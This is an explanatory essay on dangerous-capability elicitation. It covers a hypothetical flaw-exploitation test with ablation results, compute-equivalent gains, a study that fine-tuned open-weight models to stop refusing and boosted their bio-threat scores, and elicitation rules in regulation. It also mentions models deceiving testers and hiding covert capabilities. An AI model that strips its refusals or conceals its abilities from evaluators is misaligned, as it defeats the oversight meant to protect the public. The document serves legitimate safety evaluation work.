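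Some hard tasks also seem simple when computation is unlimited. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but no real computer could finish the job. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information called epiplexity, which estimates how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether that structure is useful for a particular task, so it can't be used on its own to determine whether training revealed an ability or created it. A tester can address part of the problem by limiting computing time as well as program length, and by reporting both.

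## Deciding a particular case, and what depends on it for safety

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 programs, each with a security flaw. To solve a task, the model must write an input that triggers the flaw, and a checker runs the program to confirm the answer. In the ordinary test, the model sees only the code and can reply only once, and it solves 5% of the tasks. A second team raises the score to 60% by giving the model a 3,000-word guide to finding flaws, connecting it to a terminal and a debugger so that it can run the programs, and fine-tuning it on 50 worked solutions.

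The team wants to know whether its method revealed an ability or taught one. Here are three imaginary sets of results that it might get:

| | Mostly revealed | Mostly taught | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Full method | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Without the guide | 57% | 52% | 44% |
| Without fine-tuning | 51% | 49% | 39% |
| Without tools | 9% | 41% | 20% |
| Tools only | 46% | 8% | 25% |
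| Full method, weaker model (2% in the ordinary test) | 6% | 48% | 24% |
| A fixed script runs the tools, with no model | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Full method, new kinds of flaw | 54% | 9% | 31% |
| Information needed to reach 50% | 200 bits | 12,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Tools, plus training on pass/fail marks alone | 57% | 11% | 33% |

### Taking the gain apart

Removing one component at a time can mislead. In the "mostly taught" results, the score falls by only 8 points without the guide and 11 without fine-tuning, so neither seems to matter much. Without both, it falls to 8%, because the guide and the worked solutions teach the same checklist and either can replace the other. The team therefore needs to test all eight combinations of the three components. That takes 1,600 runs, or about $16,000 at $10 a run, which a large developer can easily afford. With 200 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin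 of error of about 7 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points means little.

Even with all eight scores, the team can't credit each change with a fixed share of the gain. In the same results, adding the guide to the tools gains 41 points if the team does it before fine-tuning and 8 points if it does it afterwards, so no single figure measures the guide's contribution.

The second step is to try the method on a weaker model, as in the crossed experiments with harnesses. If the weaker model's score rises from 2% to only 6%, that suggests the stronger model's gain came from an ability it already had, while a rise to 48% suggests the gain came from the method.

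The team should also test an untrained model with random weights, but this check is weaker than it sounds. Such a model can't write a valid command, so it would score zero even if the tools could find every flaw by themselves. A script that runs the tools in a fixed order is a better check. In the mixed results, the script solves 12% of the tasks, so the tools can solve some of them without a model.

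Third, the team writes new programs with kinds of flaw that neither the guide nor the worked solutions mention. It should finalize the method before writing them, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the new tasks, and then confirm that the ordinary test still gives about 5% on the new programs. This follows the same reasoning as testing an unlearned model on held-out facts. If the score drops to 9%, most of the gain came from content about particular flaws. A score of 54% would be less conclusive, because a good guide can teach a general technique that also works on unfamiliar flaws.

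Counting bits helps with that problem. The team shortens the guide and drops examples while the model still scores 50%, then measures what is left. In the "mostly revealed" results, two sentences are enough. They contain about 200 characters, or roughly 200 bits, since compressed English takes about one bit per character. If each answer takes at least 30 bits to specify, the two sentences could hold no more than six of the 90 extra answers, and they can't teach much technique either. EDL gives a similar measurement for the fine-tuning alone. Neither count includes the debugger, which is millions of bits long, so the team still needs the script to check what the tools contribute.

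Finally, the team tries brief reinforcement learning with pass/fail marks, which supplies different information because the model gets no guide or worked solutions. If this method reaches nearly the same score as the full method, both are probably drawing on the same existing ability.

In the "mostly revealed" results, the model could already find flaws by running a program, but the ordinary test gave it no way to run one. The results don't show that it could find flaws by reading code, since it scores only 9% without tools. In the "mostly taught" results, both the model and the weaker model could already follow a checklist, and the team taught the model to find the flaws on the list.

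The mixed results don't support either description. The model keeps 26 of its 55 extra points on new kinds of flaw, but the tools could account for some of those, and the weaker model also improves a lot. More experiments might separate these contributions further. Until then, the team should report that the model solves 25% of the tasks with tools alone, 60% after instruction and 31% when the flaws are unfamiliar, and that a script solves 12%. Those figures are more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model than a verdict of "revealed" or "created".

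### What a failure leaves open

If the tasks are new and the checker works, a success proves that the model and the method together can do the task. A failure proves much less, because another method might work. Even if the full method had failed on all 200 programs, the team could be fairly confident only that this method's success rate on such tasks was below 1.5%. The best score so far is therefore a lower bound on what people can do with the model.

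Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, drew this conclusion from an early survey of prompts, tools, harnesses and fine-tuning. To compare such different techniques, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* matches, with the help of a technique, a model trained with compute *C′*, then:

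compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. Most techniques in the survey had a gain of more than 5, and fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute.

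These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments. The measure also stops making sense when extra training hardly helps. For one mathematics model, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they acknowledge that some of their estimates seem implausibly high. A large gain doesn't show whether a technique revealed an ability or supplied it, since a calculator and a well-chosen hint could have the same compute-equivalent gain.

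### Looking for an upper bound

Since testers can't try every method, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model's score reaches a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. Under that policy, a model that succeeded on each program 5% of the time would have passed none of them, even though the new method could then have raised its success rate to 60%.

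To choose a wide enough buffer, a developer needs to know how much future methods could add. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques but had too little data to measure them. They also left open whether the total gain has a ceiling. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a later paper, also found the data insufficient and recommended experiments on how well techniques combine.

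Evaluators can also try as hard as the strongest likely attacker would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, they first rewarded the larger model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

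The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. In the language of dispositions, the training mostly removed a mask, and the browser gave the model a wider ability. The training data also included biology problems, so the training may have taught the model some biology too.

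The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version failed the larger simulated networks unless it had hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so refusals weren't hiding any ability. The fine-tuned version didn't try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts. Giving the model worked solutions from a stronger model and letting it choose among several possible next steps added at most four points. The researchers extrapolated from repeated sampling that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

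Overall, the fine-tuned versions scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that level either. This is much better evidence than a low score from an ordinary test, but it isn't an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum, because their training sets were small, their harness was simple, and they did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can also apply methods developed after 2025.

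Proving an upper bound requires explaining why no method could succeed. Liu (2026) proves a simple case in *LLM Capability Limits*. If two equally likely situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, the system cannot be right more than half the time on average, however long it reasons. For example, whether a program has a flaw might depend on a setting that doesn't appear in its code. A model that beats this limit must have gained new information or a new way to act, such as a debugger that reads the setting.

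Liu also shows how to put upper and lower bounds on a system's ability when the sets of tasks and possible actions are fixed and finite, although the number of tests grows very quickly with the size of those sets. In open-ended use, if the exact same task never comes up twice, no finite number of tests can reduce the worst-case error. This result allows for a system whose behaviour on one task is unrelated to its behaviour on every other, which is too pessimistic for models that generalise. But testers would need a good theory of how models generalise to know how much less pessimistic they could be.

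In practice, developers argue that an ability is improbable. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to act without detection). It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

### Cost or origin

On one view, developers can make safety decisions without distinguishing between revealing and creating an ability. A hospital suffers the same damage whether an attacker's model could already break into its network or needed a guide to do so. The developer should therefore ask how much money, time and skill it takes to reach a dangerous level of performance, regardless of how much the model itself contributes. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly aims to uncover everything that models "can be used to achieve".

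The effort needed to teach a model an ability can also fall suddenly. An expert may take several weeks to write a good guide, but once it is published, others can copy it with no effort. The 12,000 bits in the "mostly taught" results amount to about 2,000 words of English, which anyone could send in an email. A developer would therefore be making a serious mistake by dismissing the score because the guide had created the ability.

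The opposing view is that an ability's origin matters because it helps predict how much effort attackers would need in cases nobody has measured. The team knows how much effort its own method takes on its own tasks, but attackers will use other methods and look for other flaws. If the ability was latent, a short prompt may be enough, and the model will probably find kinds of flaw that no guide describes, whereas if the team taught the ability, an attacker may need new teaching material for each new kind of flaw.

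Where a capability comes from also affects which precautions would work. In the "mostly revealed" case, keeping the guide and the worked solutions secret would achieve little, because the model scores 46% without them. In the "mostly taught" case, keeping them secret could help a great deal. Withholding the new model might not, because if the weaker model is already public, an attacker with the guide can use the weaker model and score 48%.

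The cost view seems right about what should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But nobody can measure the cost of a method that nobody has thought of, and an ability's origin is some of the best available evidence about that cost. A measured low cost should still count for more than a reassuring account of the ability's origin, because the origin is only evidence about the cost.

### What the rules ask for

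Existing rules mostly follow the cost view. The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, currently those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, as the research centre CSET explains. Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or by other means, and enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

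Developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring methods that match what likely misusers could do and how people will use the model. The methods must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers or that the tests bring out too little of its ability. The Code gives prompts, tools, extra computing and fine-tuning as examples, and it defines elicitation as including any technical work that enhances a model to measure what it could likely attain. This definition doesn't distinguish between work that reveals an ability and work that creates one. If likely attackers could build the team's method, the relevant score would be 60% in all three sets of results.

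Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in December, defines dangerous levels partly by who could use the model and at what cost. One threshold covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers helping a team with millions of dollars develop new ones. A threshold for automated research depends on whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

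The policy's main sections don't prescribe how hard testers must try to elicit these abilities. They require the company to publish a risk report, including the evaluations and their results, every three to six months. The company says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That rule left room for a safety buffer, but to apply it sensibly, a developer had to estimate how much the scores might rise with better elicitation.

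OpenAI's framework, as Wallace and colleagues quote it, sets the "High" level for biology at meaningful "counterfactual uplift" for novices who want to create known threats. A counterfactual test compares what people can do with and without the model, so it partly accounts for where the ability comes from. If a public guide lets a novice succeed with an older model, the new model adds little. For models with public weights, OpenAI also holds that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

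Developers don't always report enough detail for outsiders to judge how hard they tried to elicit a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute compared what companies had disclosed by November 2025. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lists harnesses, tools, prompt engineering and 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks, but no fine-tuning. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it lists special post-training, including versions that don't refuse, along with harnesses and prompting where relevant. But OpenAI didn't specify in its published account of the model which evaluations used which technique, so a reader who saw a low score could not tell which techniques the testers had used.
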